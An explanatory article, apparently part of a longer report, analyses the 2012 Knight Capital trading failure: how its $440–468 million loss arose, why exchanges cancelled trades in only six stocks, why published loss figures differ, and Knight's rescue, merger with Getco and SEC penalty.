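Suppose a stock has a bid of $10.00 and an ask of $10.02, and Power Peg buys 100,000 shares that no customer wants. It uses up the cheapest offers and then buys at higher prices, so Knight pays an average of $10.42 a share. When the buying stops, the price returns to its starting level. Knight has to sell quickly, and the only buyer willing to take all 100,000 shares at once offers $9.80. In this invented example, Knight loses money in three ways.

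| Cause | Loss per share | Loss on 100,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Buying at the ask and selling at the bid | $0.02 | $2,000 |
| Pushing up the price while buying | $0.40 | $40,000 |
| Selling the whole block at a discount | $0.20 | $20,000 |
| **Total** | **$0.62** | **$62,000** |

A short position loses money the same way in reverse. Knight's selling pushes the price down, and Knight must then buy the shares back for more than it received.

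No published source appears to divide Knight's actual loss among these causes. The SEC and Knight reported only totals, but other figures give a rough idea of the parts.

The gap between bid and ask probably made up a small part of the loss. Knight lost about $1.15 for each of the 397 million shares it traded, while the gap in a heavily traded stock is often one cent. At one cent a share, the gap would have cost Knight about $4 million. Even at 15 cents, Nanex's estimate for each pair of trades in Exelon, it would have cost about $60 million, or 13% of the loss.

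Knight's effect on prices cost it much more. The SEC found that in 75 of the 154 stocks, Knight made more than 20% of the trades by volume and contributed to a price move of more than 5%. These included the 37 stocks whose prices moved more than 10%. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012), published the day after the failure, reported that the losses seemed to come from selling overvalued shares back into the market at lower prices. Price moves of 5% or 10% are about the right size to explain a 7% loss, but they may not explain all of it, because Knight must have made many of its trades before prices had moved that far and it had less effect on the other 79 stocks.

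The rest would have come from closing the positions. Knight held about $7 billion of stock at one point on 1 August and had cut that to about $4.6 billion by the end of the trading day, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Knight Capital held $7 bn of stocks due to glitch* (2012). Knight could not wait for better prices because regulators require a broker to hold capital against the stocks it owns, and with positions of that size it could not have opened for business the next day.

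Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the shares "at a discount", Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported. According to CNBC, as relayed by The Markets Are Open's blog post *All Eyes On Knight Capital Group Inc. (NYSE:KCG) Now After Recent Turmoil* (2012), Knight's executives were reluctant to sell in the open market, so they waited until after the 4 p.m. close and sold everything to Goldman as one block. Goldman had plenty of bargaining power because some of the stocks were hard to sell and Knight was in a hurry.

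CNBC also reported that Goldman "charged" Knight $440 million for this, but the discount alone was probably smaller, because $440 million was Knight's own figure at the time for its entire loss. A discount that large would mean Knight lost nothing by trading at distorted prices all morning, or on the $2.4 billion of stock it had apparently shed before the close. CNBC's sources may have used "charged" loosely. Each percentage point of discount on $4.6 billion of stock would have cost Knight $46 million, so a 2% discount would explain about a fifth of the loss and a 5% discount about half. Without the terms of the Goldman sale, outsiders cannot tell whether Knight lost more during the 45 minutes or afterwards.

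### Why the exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks

Exchanges can cancel trades made at clearly mistaken prices, and Knight would have lost much less if they had cancelled most of its trades. The New York Stock Exchange reviewed trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to Bloomberg News' *Knight Survives Another Day With Short-Term Financing* (2012).

The reason goes back to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the prices of many stocks collapsed and recovered within minutes. The exchanges cancelled trades at least 60% away from the earlier prices, a threshold they picked after the crash. Traders complained that they could not have known which trades would stand. The new rules in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010) therefore took away most of the exchanges' discretion. When an event affected 20 or more stocks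 and no circuit breaker had halted them, the exchanges would cancel only trades at least 30% away from a reference price. They could make an exception for a malfunction in their own systems, but not for one at a trading firm.

The best-known example from that morning is Wizzard Software, a small company whose shares had closed at $3.50 the day before. They reached $14.76, according to Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak in *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market*. The exchange cancelled all Wizzard trades at $4.68 or above, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange*. That price is 30% above $3.60, so the exchange seems to have used $3.60 as its reference price. Wizzard's peak shows how far the orders could push a price, but it does little to explain Knight's loss, because Knight did not have to pay for the most extreme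 trades. A purchase at $4.60 stood, and if Knight later sold the share for $3.50, it lost $1.10.

Mondo Visione's list gives a minimum price for cancellation in four of the six stocks and a maximum in the other two, so the extreme trades included both purchases and sales.

The exchanges would have cancelled many more of Knight's trades if the same failure had affected between five and 19 stocks, because the threshold would have been 10% instead of 30%. One commenter had warned the SEC in 2010 that somebody could push an event into the 30% category by causing an erroneous trade in one extra stock.

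Knight asked the SEC for an exemption and did not get one, according to an Associated Press report carried by Lincoln Daily News (2012). Joyce said on CNBC that he respected the decision but "would have liked to see more flexibility". The SEC had good reason to refuse, because other firms had traded with Knight in good faith and some had presumably hedged those trades elsewhere. Cancelling one side of a hedge leaves a trader exposed on the other, as several commenters had pointed out in 2010.

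The Associated Press dated the request to the weekend after the failure, but on 2 August Knight had already said it had "traded out of its entire erroneous trade position", in a statement quoted in The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (2012). If the exchanges had then cancelled Knight's purchases, Knight would have owed shares it had already sold. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, later said the agency had no concrete plan to change the rules in response, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*.

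### Why the published figures differ

The 2 August statement put the loss at about $440 million before tax, and Knight Capital's next quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2012), repeated that figure. In its third-quarter results that October, Knight Capital (2012) raised the total to $461.1 million, made up of $457.6 million in trading losses and $3.5 million in professional fees. Knight Capital's annual report, *Form 10-K*, gave $468.1 million because it included further legal and professional costs.

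The SEC's "over $460 million" figure probably comes from the October total, which includes the fees. If so, the SEC was slightly wrong to describe it all as a loss on the positions.

The fees account for only $3.5 million of the increase between August and October. The other $17.6 million came from a larger trading loss, which neither the October results nor the discussion of results in the annual report explains. The August figure was approximate and may have been a low first estimate, since Knight announced it only a day after the failure, before the trades had settled.

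The trading loss averaged about $170,000 a second, or $10 million a minute, over 45 minutes. These rates are somewhat misleading because Knight was still losing money when it sold the positions later in the day. The loss also averaged about $2.2 million for each of the 212 customer orders.

Some reports used a much larger number. Wagner (2012) wrote in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* that Knight "lost $764.3 million in the third quarter because of a software glitch". This was the quarter's total loss to ordinary shareholders, and it includes large non-cash accounting entries.

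| Item, third quarter of 2012 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Trading loss from 1 August | 457.6 |
| Professional fees | 3.5 |
| Write-down of goodwill and other intangible assets | 143.0 |
| Profit from the rest of the business | −1.2 |
| **Loss before tax** | **602.9** |
| Tax benefit | −213.0 |
| **Net loss** | **389.9** |
| "Deemed dividend" to the investors who rescued Knight | 373.4 |
| Remainder, probably the regular dividend to those investors | 1.0 |
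| **Loss to ordinary shareholders** | **764.3** |

The profit, tax benefit and remainder come from subtracting Knight's published figures from one another. The deemed dividend arose because the rescuers could convert their investment into ordinary shares at $1.50 each, below the market price. Accounting rules treat this discount as a payment to the rescuers. It was a cost to the existing shareholders, who were left with a much smaller part of the company, but Knight did not lose that money on 1 August. Knight's per-share figures imply that the trading loss and fees cost it about $300 million after tax.

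### What happened to Knight

Knight had about $1.5 billion in shareholders' equity at the end of June, more than three times the loss, but only $365 million in cash. It also depended on brokers that could immediately send their orders elsewhere, and several did. Its shares fell 32% on the day of the failure and another 63% the next day, to $2.58. In its quarterly report, Knight acknowledged "substantial doubt" about whether it could have stayed in business.

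Knight raised $400 million on 6 August from six firms: Jefferies, Blackstone, Getco, Stephens, Stifel Nicolaus and TD Ameritrade. In return they received preferred stock they could convert into about 73% of the company. Companies usually need their shareholders' approval to sell such a large stake, but the New York Stock Exchange waived this after Knight said its survival was at risk. Fees and other expenses came to $40.5 million, so Knight received $359.5 million.

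In August 2012, Knight told investors that its brokerage subsidiaries had met their capital requirements "at all times". The SEC later found that the failure had caused "significant net capital problems". Knight may have come close to breaching the requirements without doing so, but the SEC did not say what the problems were.

In December 2012 Knight agreed to merge with Getco, a trading firm that had taken part in the rescue. The merger closed on 1 July 2013 and created KCG Holdings.

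The SEC said its October 2013 case against Knight was its first under the Market Access Rule. The $12 million penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant, at its own expense, to review how it developed and installed software, how it controlled its order routers, whether its capital limits could automatically block orders, and how it responded to incidents. The consultant had to send its report to both Knight and the SEC's staff. Knight could object to a recommendation as impractical or too burdensome, but it then had to propose another way to achieve the same result.

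The SEC used the rule in 2015 against Goldman Sachs, the bank that had bought Knight's unwanted shares. According to the SEC (2015), Goldman had sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders to exchanges in less than an hour in August 2013, after a configuration error in new trading software. Goldman paid $7 million to settle.
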